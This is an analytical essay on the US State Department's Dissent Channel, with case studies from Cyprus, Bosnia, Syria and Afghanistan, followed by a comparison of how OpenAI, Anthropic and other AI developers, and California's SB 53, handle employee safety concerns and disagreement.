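Kerry met the signers five days after the leak, far sooner than the rule requires a reply. The publicity probably sped up the meeting, but the 51 Syria specialists might well have got one without it, since Kerry shared their views. Secretary Warren Christopher had also met the people who wrote a 30-page dissent on the Balkans in the 1990s.

Publicity brought in people the channel cannot reach. Biden had to defend the policy on television. Deeks and her co-author wondered whether the leak began a campaign to make Congress act. Congress could have authorised strikes, and only a public argument was likely to move it. Sanger thought the memo had leaked so fast that someone clearly meant to show Obama that his own diplomats could not support his caution.

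Common Dreams (2016) carried a harsher interpretation. Kerry was already known to favour military pressure, and the critic saw no reason to think that the signers had ever had trouble expressing their views. The critic argued that they used the Dissent Channel to make a position held by senior officials look independent. The signers' policy was close to Kerry's. But officials who can state their opinions in meetings may still not get an answer, and Sanger's report suggests that some of the signers had not. They had also watched a policy fail for five years, which is enough to explain the memo without any coordination with Kerry.

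The leak also hurt the signers' own cause. Kerry could not speak freely to them, because anything he conceded might be reported the next day as a split with the President. His fear was reasonable, since everyone at the meeting agreed to keep the details private and several participants then described it to the *New York Times*.

More seriously, the memo's plan depended on frightening Assad. In May Kerry had warned that it would be a dangerous mistake for Assad to conclude that the United States had no "Plan B". The leak led Biden to respond publicly, and Sanger observed that Assad had probably now read the dissent and heard Biden's argument that the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no viable military way to force him to make peace. A private memo could have strengthened Kerry's position in the Situation Room without Assad learning how unlikely the strikes were.

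The leak's effect on trust is harder to judge. *Kerry meets diplomats who dissented on Syria policy* (Lee, 2016) reports that Kerry's spokesman, John Kirby, had described the channel as a way to express views "candidly and privately" and still cited its confidentiality after the meeting. Employees kept using the channel, and about 1,000 signed the travel-ban dissent seven months later. That message also leaked, and some signers may have expected it to. If so, the channel was ceasing to be a private way to reach the Secretary.

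Authors can also suffer for a leak they had no part in. In late 1992 someone leaked one of Merry's ordinary classified cables to CBS News, which broadcast part of it. The Treasury blamed the broadcast for a market crisis in Tokyo and wanted Merry fired, although the real cause was a botched translation of an interview with someone else. It would be just as unfair to blame all 51 signers of the Syria memo for the 2016 leak, since one person could have leaked it, and that person may not have been a signer.

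### Fifty-one names on one memo

Collecting signatures makes a leak much more likely, because every possible signer has to see the text. The Congressional Research Service made the same point about the travel-ban message. Suppose that each reader of a draft independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. With 51 readers, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>51</sup>, or about 40%. With 1,000 readers, a leak is practically certain. The 1% is invented, but the chance rises steeply with any plausible figure.

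Signatures also change what the Secretary learns from a message. Kirby said the number of signatures showed "that Syria matters to a lot of the people who work here", according to VOA (2016). His reply was polite, but it addressed the number, not the argument. A department that responds to the number of signatures gives its employees a reason to write petitions, which was Rogers's complaint about the Blood telegram.

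The number of signers still matters, because the Secretary should know if most of the people who carry out a policy think it is failing, even if he already knows all their arguments. But 51 signatures do not make the argument 51 times stronger, because the signers agreed to one text rather than reaching 51 separate conclusions. A text that many people have to accept tends to lose the details on which the signers differ. That may be why the Syria memo was so general about the strikes, although the draft alone is not enough to confirm this.

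A group could keep the useful part of mass signature with fewer drawbacks if one or two people wrote the argument and each supporter added a few lines of first-hand knowledge. The Secretary would then learn something from each signatory. For example, the former deputy ambassador in Damascus could describe how Assad's officials had reacted to earlier threats, and the desk officer could list the ceasefire violations that had gone unanswered.

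### Being right and being heard

Nobody can say with confidence whether the 51 signers were right. Their criticism of the existing policy holds up well, since the war went on and Assad kept bombing, as they had predicted. Their claim that strikes would have done better remains untested. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, but that was more than eight years later and under very different conditions, so it doesn't show what American strikes would have achieved in 2016.

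The Dissent Channel works if the Secretary reads a memo and responds to its arguments, whether or not the memo is right. By that standard the Syria memo did fairly well. Kerry read it within days, met some of the signers and gave them substantive objections. DW's *Kerry meets diplomats who dissented with Obama on Syria* (2016) reported that Kirby said the government was still considering "other options". The department has not published a substantive written reply, so outsiders cannot judge whether the signers ever got full answers.

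The channel failed to keep the memo confidential, which makes the rest of the case hard to interpret. Kerry may have responded as he did because the rule required a response, because he agreed with the signers, or because reporters were asking about the memo. A dissent from one unknown officer, on a subject no newspaper was following, would be a much better test of the rule, but because the department keeps dissents secret, the public is least likely to hear about such a case.

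## Whether dissent messages have changed policy

The officer's memo opposing the arms sale could persuade the Secretary to cancel the sale or approve fewer missiles. The Secretary could also approve the sale as planned but remember the officer's argument when the buyer asks to buy more. Or the memo could change nothing and stay on file until a congressional committee asks who objected.

The public evidence contains no clear example of a dissent message changing major foreign policy, such as by getting a sale cancelled. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2017, from the few messages then public, that dissents "may rarely impact foreign policy". There is better evidence that dissents have changed how officials carried out a policy.

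### How often diplomats use the channel

Diplomats send few dissent messages, though published counts differ because they cover different periods. Bird counted 123 between 1971 and November 1984. Some later accounts give that figure as the total for the channel's first forty years, which understates its use by more than half. The Foreign Service Journal reported more than 250 messages in the first three decades. Berndt and Holzer found 404 in the department's retired files, which matches their average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017.

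All three sources agree that 1977 was the busiest year of the early decades, but Bird gives 28 messages, the magazine 30, and Berndt and Holzer 33. None of them explains the difference, but they may have differed on which of Arthur Purcell's labour reports from Melbourne to count as dissents. The figure of 33 is probably the best, since it comes with a description of the department's own files.

According to The Foreign Service Journal, employees sent 75 messages in the four years of the Carter administration and only 84 in the twelve years of Reagan and the first President Bush. The magazine's list shows one message in 2002, one in 2008 and 14 in 2010, so the two messages in 2000, which it calls a low, were the low only for the first three decades. Employees sent an average of about six a year from 1994 to 2010.

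Even these totals overstate dissent on foreign policy, because about 50 of the first 200 messages dealt with general topics such as housing allowances.

### Road signs, budget votes and the Khmer Rouge

In 1984 Bird interviewed dozens of people about the channel and learned of a few messages that had made a difference. In one, an officer in Panama recommended warning signs on the Pan-American Highway because it was so dangerous for American travellers, and the signs were put up.

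The Geneva officer who objected to Gregory Newell's refusal to support any new UN spending also won a partial change in policy, and this is the clearest public case of a dissent message causing one. Newell fought the dissent, but another assistant secretary, Elliott Abrams, supported it, and the dispute twice went up to the department's second- and third-ranking officials. They kept Newell's ban but let the ambassador to the UN, Jeane Kirkpatrick, make exceptions. They probably would not have done so without the dissent, because the dispute was over the officer's own proposal to leave more discretion to American delegations.

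Junior officers at the American mission to the UN nearly reversed the Carter administration's decision to vote to seat the delegation of the Khmer Rouge, who had killed well over a million Cambodians before Vietnam drove them from power. Donald McHenry, a senior diplomat at the mission, disagreed with the officers' dissent but thought it reasonable enough to deserve a debate, so he helped them redraft it. The memo persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. The dissenters had only that memo, though, and officials from the bureau responsible for the region could keep going back to Vance until he changed his mind again. They argued that unseating the Khmer Rouge would alienate friendly governments in South-East Asia and reward Vietnam's invasion.

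Other dissenters made good forecasts but had no visible effect. An officer at a consulate in Poland predicted martial law, but the Polish government imposed it before the department replied. An officer suggested to Bird that the department could do little by then except congratulate the dissenter.

In June 1978 a political counsellor wrote that President Mobutu of Zaire would fall sooner or later, and recommended working with Belgium and France to remove him. Berndt and Holzer list dissents on Mobutu's regime among those that seem prescient. But the forecast gave no date, so it was almost certain to come true, and Mobutu's fall in 1997 does not show that the United States should have helped to overthrow him in 1978.

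### Cyprus, 1974

Thomas Boyatt sent his dissent memo on Cyprus on 9 August 1974, after the coup and the Turkish invasion, although many accounts present it as a warning that Henry Kissinger ignored. The military junta in Greece, led by General Dimitrios Ioannides, had overthrown the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios, on 15 July and put Nikos Sampson in his place. Turkey invaded five days later, on behalf of the island's Turkish minority.

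Boyatt had given his warnings earlier, through ordinary cables, as The Foreign Service Journal points out. According to the memo, published with the reply as the State Department's *Critique of the Substantive Handling of the Cyprus Crisis* (1974), the department suggested on 17 May that Henry Tasca, the ambassador in Athens, get word to Ioannides that the United States opposed removing Makarios. The department predicted that a coup would lead to a direct confrontation between Greece and Turkey. Tasca argued against delivering the message. Officials in Washington eventually heard by telephone that somebody had delivered it at an "appropriate level", below Ioannides. The department had therefore turned Boyatt's advice into an instruction of sorts before the coup, but the embassy did not carry it out properly.

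Boyatt wrote his memo in response to Kissinger's request for views, including dissenting ones, on the handling of the crisis. He argued that a strong warning to Ioannides would have prevented the coup, and that pressure on Athens to remove Sampson after the coup could have prevented the invasion. He conceded that neither claim could be proved. He recommended "maximum pressure on Turkey" to withdraw most of its troops in exchange for a federation in which Turkish Cypriots would govern themselves. He wrote that partition would work no better in Cyprus than in Ireland or Palestine.

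The department's published reply to Boyatt is a reasoned answer of several pages, although Bird wrote that the department only acknowledged receipt. Samuel Lewis, the acting head of the Policy Planning Staff, apologised for the delay and then took up Boyatt's arguments one by one. He wrote that the peace Boyatt wanted to preserve had rested on second-class status for Turkish Cypriots, so it was not obviously stable. A stronger warning might have made Ioannides back down, but it might also have left Washington caught between an angry Turkey and a junta that had carried out its coup anyway, with American bases in both countries at risk. Lewis saw "no basic disagreement" on current policy, though he doubted that maximum pressure on Turkey could guarantee a result.

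This reply was substantive but came far too late to be useful. On 14 August, five days after the date on Boyatt's memo, Turkey began a second offensive that left it holding more than a third of the island.

The memo almost certainly didn't change events in Cyprus. It came too late to affect the coup or the first invasion, and nothing in the record suggests that it changed American pressure on Turkey in the few days before the second invasion. In *The Foreign Service Journal*'s *In Defense of Dissent* (2016), Boyatt writes that keeping his dissent in house has haunted him, because going public might have stopped the coup. Publicizing the warnings he sent in the spring might have done so, but he wrote the dissent memo after the coup had happened.

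The memo did improve Boyatt's reputation. Almost thirty years after the crisis, Kissinger told a lunch of retired diplomats that Boyatt had written "a prescient memorandum that did not receive the attention it deserved", as Boyatt recalls in The Foreign Service Journal. By then Kissinger had been out of office for decades and could no longer act on the memo.

The memo had its largest effect as a record. On 2 October 1975, a House committee under Otis Pike subpoenaed the text for its investigation of how American intelligence had performed in recent crises. Kissinger refused to provide it. In a letter of 14 October, among the papers in the Ford Presidential Library's *Intelligence* (1975), he offered to testify and to supply a summary, without names, of all the contrary advice he had received. He argued that Congress should question the people who made policy, not the junior officers who had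 advised them. He recalled earlier committees that had punished diplomats for their opinions, and predicted that if Congress could read dissents, the channel would "soon cease to be a viable instrument".

Pike replied that the best evidence of what Boyatt had said was "what Mr. Boyatt said". Kissinger then offered an "amalgamation" that would contain the memo's paragraphs in full, mixed with paragraphs from other documents, with no authors named. Pike objected that a dictionary would comply with the subpoena by that standard, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The committee still accepted the offer by eight votes to five, on condition that someone swore it contained the whole memo. Boyatt signed the affidavit himself, according to a transcript in the Ford Presidential Library.

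### Bosnia, 1993

The Congressional Research Service names one dissent that seemed to affect policy, a leaked 1992 message on Bosnia. Some people credit it with helping to bring about the Dayton accords, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995. However, there is doubt about the message's date, whether it was sent through the Dissent Channel, and whether it affected policy.

The best-known leaked dissent on Bosnia was a letter of April 1993 to Secretary of State Warren Christopher. Walker, in *When Is It Ethical to Resign in Protest*, calls it a joint Dissent Channel message. But in an oral history interview, *Janet Bogue* (2025), Bogue recalls that the signers "did not use the dissent channel". Her account carries more weight because she was the desk officer for Yugoslavia, signed the letter and spoke for the signers when they met Christopher. Other officers did use the channel to press their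 views on Bosnia, according to a document in the Congressional Record (1994). The Congressional Research Service may have been describing one of their messages, though the 1993 letter fits its description better except for the year.

Bosnian Serb forces were then besieging Sarajevo and driving Muslims from their homes. Bogue says that officials between her office and the Secretary rewrote memos to play down the atrocities and emphasize the risks of getting involved. So Marshall Harris, the Bosnia desk officer, proposed writing to Christopher directly. Bogue remembers 12 people signing, while Rubin (2013), who also signed, remembers 13. They asked for military action, most immediately to break the sieges.

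Late on a Friday, Bogue took the letter to a friend on Christopher's staff, who ran down to the garage and handed it to Christopher through his car window. Christopher met the signers on Monday and asked how an intervention would end and how American forces would get out. Afterwards the signers agreed that he had listened seriously and that nothing would change. The letter was in the *New York Times* by Thursday.

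For a few weeks policy seemed to shift. By 1 May President Clinton had agreed in principle to air strikes, according to a chronology in Time. But Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the UN, had separately urged air strikes in her own memo, as the Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. Aides Urge Use of Military Force in Bosnia* reported, and Clinton is more likely to have acted on her advice than on a letter from desk officers. The shift did not last, and on 21 July Christopher ruled out military action to stop the fighting around Sarajevo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rules Out Military Force to Aid Bosnians*.

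Harris and two colleagues resigned in August. One of them, the Croatia desk officer Stephen Walker, concluded that formal dissent had failed, since twelve people had tried it and he saw no reason a thirteenth would do better. He also said that policymakers had shut his office out because they suspected it of leaking. Christopher met several dozen mid-level diplomats that month to head off a wider revolt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4th State Dept. Officer Quits Over Bosnia*.

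American policy toward Bosnia changed decisively only in August and September 1995. Bosnian Serb forces had massacred thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July, and three American negotiators died on the road to Sarajevo in August. In an account published by AFSA, an official who worked in the European bureau at the time remembers the weeks after the negotiators' deaths as the turning point.

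The signers claim little influence. Asked whether the dissent changed policy, Rubin answered "Not directly", though he believes it helped create the climate for the later shift. Bogue says that within a year the government had done most of what the letter proposed, but that a lot had happened in Bosnia in the meantime. Boyatt claims much more in The Foreign Service Journal, writing that policy changed dramatically "within a short period". He includes the bombing of Belgrade among the results, although NATO bombed Belgrade in 1999, over Kosovo, more than three years after Dayton.

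Without the letter, Clinton would still have had to respond to Albright's memo, the television pictures from Sarajevo, an angry Congress and, two years later, the Srebrenica massacre. He would probably still have reached the Dayton agreement. But Christopher would have taken longer to learn what his own desk officers knew, because their superiors were editing it out. The letter reached him outside both the Dissent Channel and the chain of command.

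### Afghanistan, 2021

The embassy staff in Kabul sent their dissent on 13 July 2021, which left time to act before the Taliban took the city on 15 August.

Accounts differ on what the signers of the Kabul embassy's dissent message recommended. *The American Conservative* reported a belief that they had advised an earlier withdrawal date. The *Wall Street Journal*, which revealed the message a few days after Kabul fell, reported that its 23 signers warned of a rapid collapse and wanted evacuation flights to begin by 1 August. These proposals are nearly opposite, because an earlier withdrawal would have removed the troops who could protect an evacuation. The *Journal*'s version is more specific and fits better with what embassy staff would worry about.

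The White House announced on 14 July that it would start flying out Afghans who had worked for the United States, and the first flight landed in America on 30 July. The flights began by the signers' deadline, but the government must have been planning them before it received the message. The dissent may have made officials move faster or prepare for more people. Secretary Antony Blinken told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that year that he had "factored what I read and heard into my thinking and into my actions", in testimony that Berndt and Holzer quote. He could have meant that he changed the timetable or only that he briefly considered the message.

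The dissent could hardly have saved the Afghan government, which depended on an army that had stopped fighting. It could have affected how many people got out before crowds surrounded the airport. To find out whether it did, a historian would have to compare the evacuation plans of 12 July with those of a week or two later and check whether the changes included what the embassy had proposed.

In 2023 Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, threatened to hold Blinken in contempt for withholding the message from Congress, and Blinken agreed to let members see it with the signers' names hidden. The American Conservative called the disclosure a breach of faith with employees who had never expected outsiders to read their words.

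That complaint is fair from the signers' side, but a committee investigating whether the government ignored a warning needs to see the warning and has good reason not to rely on a summary by the department it is investigating. Hiding the names was a reasonable compromise when there were 23 signers, but it would have done little to protect Boyatt, because everyone knew he was the author.

Dissents reached a record number in 1977, after Pike's committee had obtained the Cyprus memo in late 1975. Kissinger had predicted that disclosure would kill the channel. The record does not prove that disclosure is harmless, because Carter had become President by then and his administration was friendlier to dissent. But it suggests that employees pay more attention to how their current leaders treat dissenters than to past disclosures to Congress.

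### Gaza and the years since 2025

Less is known about the dissents on the war in Gaza. Employees sent several messages in the autumn of 2023. In one that reporters obtained, employees called for the United States to support a ceasefire and criticise Israel publicly. The Biden administration kept supplying Israel with weapons. It did support pauses in the fighting, but allied governments and aid organisations were also demanding them, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the dissents contributed.

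Since January 2025 there has been even less evidence of whether dissent messages change policy. The dissent from USAID's mission in Mexico is public mainly because its author won an award for it, and it did not save the agency. The author says the Secretary denied that the cable existed. If so, he is unlikely to explain what he did about it.

### Containment or slow influence

Hannah Gurman, a historian at New York University, thinks governments like the channel because it fails to change policy. In an article that Offenbach quotes in *H-Diplo Article Review*, she argues that the channel did more to "isolate, discipline, and contain dissent" than to advance dissenters' positions. An officer who has sent the Secretary a memo and received a polite answer has officially been heard, and is less likely to call a reporter.

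Some diplomats have reached the same conclusion. According to Bird, a group of reformers in the Open Forum said in 1984 that the channel was widely viewed as "merely a management tool for letting the system vent bottled-up pressures". Ten years after resigning over the Iraq war, a former officer called the channel "basically a fraud" in The Foreign Service Journal (2013) and still thought resigning had been the better way to dissent.

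Boyatt, quoted in The Nation, describes the same process more kindly, saying that the channel "helps to defuse the inevitable tensions policy disagreements generate". Whether that is a defect depends on whether policymakers still consider the dissenter's argument once the tension has eased.

Berndt and Holzer believe that the arguments in dissent messages often continue to influence officials. In their account, officials include dissents in discussions already under way or begin a review because of one. They may also adjust a policy or its timetable, or consult offices that had no part in the decision. Some dissents that changed nothing at the time influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. They write that recent dissents have led to new policies.

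Both sides have weak evidence. Gurman had access to only a few messages, mostly from the Nixon and Ford years, when a hostile White House and a secretive Secretary made containment of dissent more likely. Offenbach finds her convincing but notes that she cites nothing from the Nixon presidential archives and leaves Nixon's role in creating the channel unclear. Berndt and Holzer know the files much better, but Holzer used to oversee the channel, and the recent successes they mention are still classified, so readers can't check them.

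The two theories are also compatible, since a memo can calm its author and still persuade an official. They differ in what they predict when a dissent fails to change policy. If the channel works by containing dissent, the dissenters should mostly stay quiet afterwards. The Bosnia signers did not. Three resignations followed within months of their meeting with Christopher, though they had written a letter instead of using the channel. The Syria memo and the travel-ban dissent leaked almost at once. Containment therefore works badly on subjects that employees care about intensely. It may work well on other subjects, but this is hard to tell from silence after a reply, because an author who found the reply convincing would also be silent.

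If a dissent shaped a decision five years later, its arguments should appear in the memos behind that decision, preferably with some sign of where they came from. There is such evidence in the Geneva case but not in the Bosnia case. A dissent can have influence without leaving this evidence, since people forget where they got their ideas, but a defender of the channel could claim such influence for any dissent that later events proved right.

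### Why nobody can compute a success rate

Outsiders cannot calculate what share of dissent messages changed anything. They know roughly how many were sent, but they would also need to know how each dispute ended, and for most messages they do not even know the subject.

Bird learned about more than 20 of the 123 messages sent by 1984, and reports two, from Panama and Geneva, that clearly changed something. If he knew the outcome of exactly 20, the overall success rate could be anywhere from about 2%, if the other 103 all failed, to about 85%, if they all succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but his evidence alone cannot narrow the range.

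The hidden messages almost certainly differ from the known ones. Employees and reporters have most reason to leak a dissent about a war or a presidential order, which is also the kind a Secretary has least power to grant. A dissent that led the department to fix a visa rule would not make the news. The messages released under the Freedom of Information Act have a different bias, because they are decades old and come from a period when the channel also handled housing allowances and travel by members of Congress. Officials who defend the channel have good reason to remember its successes.

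Even opening all the files would not show whether dissents change policy, because dissenters tend to write when a policy is going badly, and governments tend to change policies that are going badly. Some policy changes will therefore follow a dissent even if nobody read it. A fair test would compare disputes that produced a dissent with similar disputes that did not.

The State Department could do much of this work without releasing any messages. The 404 files are few enough for one historian to record the subject of each dissent, when the department replied, and whether, within a year, officials changed the policy or how it was carried out and cited the dissent as a reason. The department could then publish the totals.

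## What AI developers and AI law provide for disagreement now

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for employees who want to raise a concern about AI safety. Neither company publicly promises a reasoned reply to an employee who thinks a permitted decision is wrong. OpenAI comes closer, because its policy accepts objections to decisions that break no rule if the employee thinks somebody could be harmed. But its reviewers mainly check how the company made the decision. Anthropic's published policy covers suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's commitments on managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic also has an internal forum for other safety concerns but has published very little about it. American law also mostly protects people who report a violation or a specific danger.

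### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 separates misconduct from AI Safety Concerns (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct means breaking a law, regulation or company policy, or endangering health and safety in the workplace. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy's examples include misleading answers from a model, weak protection against a known kind of misuse, and gaps in the launch process. An employee can raise such a concern without identifying a broken rule.

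When an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI investigates. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, and then gives it to a team with no conflict of interest. The investigators collect documents, interview the people involved and try to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The employee gets an update within 30 days of the report unless there are extenuating circumstances. If the report was about retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may also check on the employee 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

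OpenAI encourages employees to raise an AI Safety Concern first in ordinary discussions about research, products and launches, because judging such a concern can take a lot of context. Employees who are uncomfortable doing that, or who think the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team at any time. They can also report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages.

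Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject. They try to establish whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If they conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision in which the appropriate people took part, the review can end there. They may instead escalate the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that none of this is a formal investigation.

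A review like this would catch an executive who approved a launch without seeing a bad test result. It would probably not help if everyone had seen the result and misjudged it, which is the usual situation in a policy disagreement. President Johnson's officials knew that George Ball opposed escalation in Vietnam, so a review that checked only whether the right people had heard the arguments could have approved the decision to escalate.

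OpenAI has a reasonable argument for limiting the review. Compliance staff are unlikely to know better than the company's researchers how long a model needs testing, so if they could overrule a launch, they would be deciding a question outside their expertise. But the policy does not require Compliance to ask the people who made the decision to answer the objection, which Compliance could do without judging the answer itself.

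The policy also sets no deadline for reviewing an AI Safety Concern, since the two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the part on misconduct. For safety concerns, Compliance is supposed to help ensure "timely consideration", tell the employee when the review has ended, and communicate the outcome "to the extent appropriate". OpenAI could therefore finish reviewing an objection to a launch after the launch, and give no reasons, without breaking the policy.

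Some violations also fall under the slower route. The policy lists noncompliance with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, as an AI Safety Concern, but treats an *intentional* violation of a safety policy as misconduct. If a team skips a required test, whether it did so on purpose may determine whether the employee who noticed gets an investigation and an update within 30 days. That employee will often have no way of knowing the team's intent. OpenAI invites people to report possible misconduct when they are unsure, so it would be sensible to report the skipped test as both an AI Safety Concern and possible misconduct.

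OpenAI's policy protects employees from reprisal more generously than the law that covers most federal employees. It covers anyone who reasonably believes that an AI Safety Concern "needs to be further addressed", even if reasonable people could disagree about it. Its definition of retaliation includes isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities, and people who retaliate can be dismissed. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company has to be able to criticise poor work, but Arthur Purcell's superiors in Melbourne also presented their low ratings as honest feedback, and it took a grievance board to find otherwise. OpenAI's policy lists a grievance committee only for "some international locations".

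### What OpenAI changed after 2024

The first version that OpenAI published, in October 2024, distinguished reports of misconduct from "concerns about business or policy decisions", such as objections to its strategic priorities, research plans, launches or general direction (OpenAI, 2024). The second category is close to the definition of policy disagreement.

OpenAI referred these concerns to the teams responsible for the subject, so an objection to a launch could go back to the people who planned it. The company promised to review every concern but set no deadline. It said employees who gave their names might receive feedback, "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis".

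The 2026 version is better for an employee who is worried about harm, because Compliance can now take the concern as far as a committee of the board. But it no longer has a category for disagreements unrelated to harm. Suppose an employee thinks OpenAI should spend its computing power on medical research instead of a video app. The 2024 version named a weak route for that objection, but the employee must now rely on what OpenAI calls "normal, good-faith dialogue".

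OpenAI says it expects, values and protects internal disagreement. It asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, but a decision made carefully and in good faith can still be wrong. Employees also can't judge the reasoning unless they see it, and the policy doesn't require anyone to show it to them.

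Employees who remain dissatisfied may go to a government agency without telling the company first. They are less free to go to the press. OpenAI (2026) says in its announcement of the revised policy that it still bars current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and gives national security as a reason. OpenAI's page still carried the January date in July 2026. Like William Macomber at the State Department in 1971, OpenAI wants to hear disagreement but keep it internal.

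### Anthropic's reporting line and its forum

Anthropic published its policy on reporting noncompliance with the RSP in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies, had been campaigning for companies to publish such policies. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because Anthropic had not published its policies for other violations, including breaches of the law unrelated to the RSP.

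Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP (Jared Kaplan at the time). Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead. The policy also seems to cover research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models, although AIWI was unsure how far this extended.

Anthropic committed to monitoring whether people follow the policy, through internal and external reviews. AIWI counted this as a first among frontier AI developers. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 to match version 3.0 of the RSP. The revised policy provides for informal outreach as well as formal reports, and for quarterly updates to the board.

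What the reporting line covers depends on the wording of the RSP, which changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, after four revisions in less than five months. An employee who thinks the company has broken a commitment first has to check that the current version still includes it. The document also opens with recommendations for the whole industry, and presumably nobody can report Anthropic for not following them.

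An employee who disagrees with a decision that the RSP allows has to use another channel. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents in which someone may be using Anthropic's services to do harm, the anonymous line for potential RSP violations, and a "general concern sharing forum for suggesting safety improvements".

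The forum is the channel for policy disagreements about safety, such as an argument that the company tests its models too briefly or gives a particular risk too little attention. Anthropic says the channels together let employees raise everything from immediate concerns to long-term risks, with confidentiality protections that let them speak without fear of retaliation. The hub does not specify who reads the forum, whether anyone has to reply, or when.

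These details matter more than the existence of a forum. If researchers across the company can read the forum, a colleague with relevant data can correct or strengthen an objection within an hour, which could not happen with a confidential memo to the Secretary of State. But the State Department's Innovation Portal and its old Sounding Board also let employees post ideas, and the department did not have to answer them. Anthropic may answer every post, but an outsider cannot tell from what it has published, and the hub's existence would not entitle a new employee to an answer.

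### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

AIWI reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published either none of their whistleblowing policies or only fragments. In January 2026 it still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had yet to publish theirs.

AIWI's *AI Companies* grades six developers on how much they disclose. At Level 0 a company confirms that it has a policy, and at Level 1 it publishes the policy. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, what the company did about them, and how many of the people who made reports later left the company. All six companies reach Level 0 and none reaches Level 2. Only OpenAI has a "Yes" for Level 1, but the table seems to be out of date, because AIWI announced that Anthropic had published a policy in December.

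Companies have offered little explanation for the secrecy. In a survey published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, xAI said it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". Every company's internal policy applies mainly to its own people, so this reason does not explain why outsiders shouldn't read it. xAI again reported a non-public policy in the survey the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in November. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

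AIWI argues that these documents contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. Companies in other industries, including the brewer Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML, publish theirs. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% also published statistics on whistleblowing cases. An AI developer might have to leave out details that would identify someone or reveal a weakness in a model, but it could still publish the total number of reports and how long it took to handle them.

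An unpublished policy may still be a good one. Google DeepMind, for example, could promise its researchers a written answer to every objection without telling anyone else. The main drawback is that people deciding where to work can't compare companies' promises before they accept a job. AIWI reports that Google as a whole ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, though the evaluation did not test how Google's AI researchers disagree with their managers.

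### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI developer has published. AIWI had assessed the three-page 2024 version with a group of lawyers and academics and sent OpenAI its recommendations. By AIWI's preliminary count, the new 13-page version significantly or partially addressed eight of the 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations.

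AIWI lists the separate treatment of AI Safety Concerns and the new deadlines among the main improvements, but does not mention that the deadlines apply only to misconduct. An employee who read the assessment but not the policy could easily expect an answer within 30 days to an objection about a launch.

AIWI also found gaps. The policy has no appeal process, and employees who disagree with an outcome have no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI explains little about how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers and executives. Its promise to get an employee's consent before revealing their identity appears only in the appendix for the European Union. OpenAI doesn't publish how many people use the system or what happens to them.

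These criticisms are fair, but AIWI judged the policy mainly by standards written for reports of wrongdoing, including the European Union's whistleblowing directive and the principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. A company could meet such standards and still have no duty to explain a lawful decision to an employee who thinks it reckless. High marks from AIWI are therefore weak evidence that a company handles policy disagreement well.

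AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many do not know or understand their own company's system. One wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and another expected that using official channels would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. At least one former insider said managers would automatically learn when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no figures for how common these views are, and people who distrust their employer are probably more likely to talk to a whistleblowing group. Even so, a company could easily fix the training problem by requiring everyone to take the course.

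AIWI recommends that employees consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern inside the company. It cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure makes internal reporting look riskier than it is, because most people try the company first, and a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. AIWI notes that about three-quarters of those who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had reported internally first.

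The advice is sound for an employee about to accuse an executive of breaking the law, but it fits ordinary disagreement less well. A researcher should not normally need a lawyer to ask for more testing time, and hiring one could make a technical argument adversarial.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who warn the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone with authority over them at the company, if their work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

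The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act sets a high threshold for catastrophe. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

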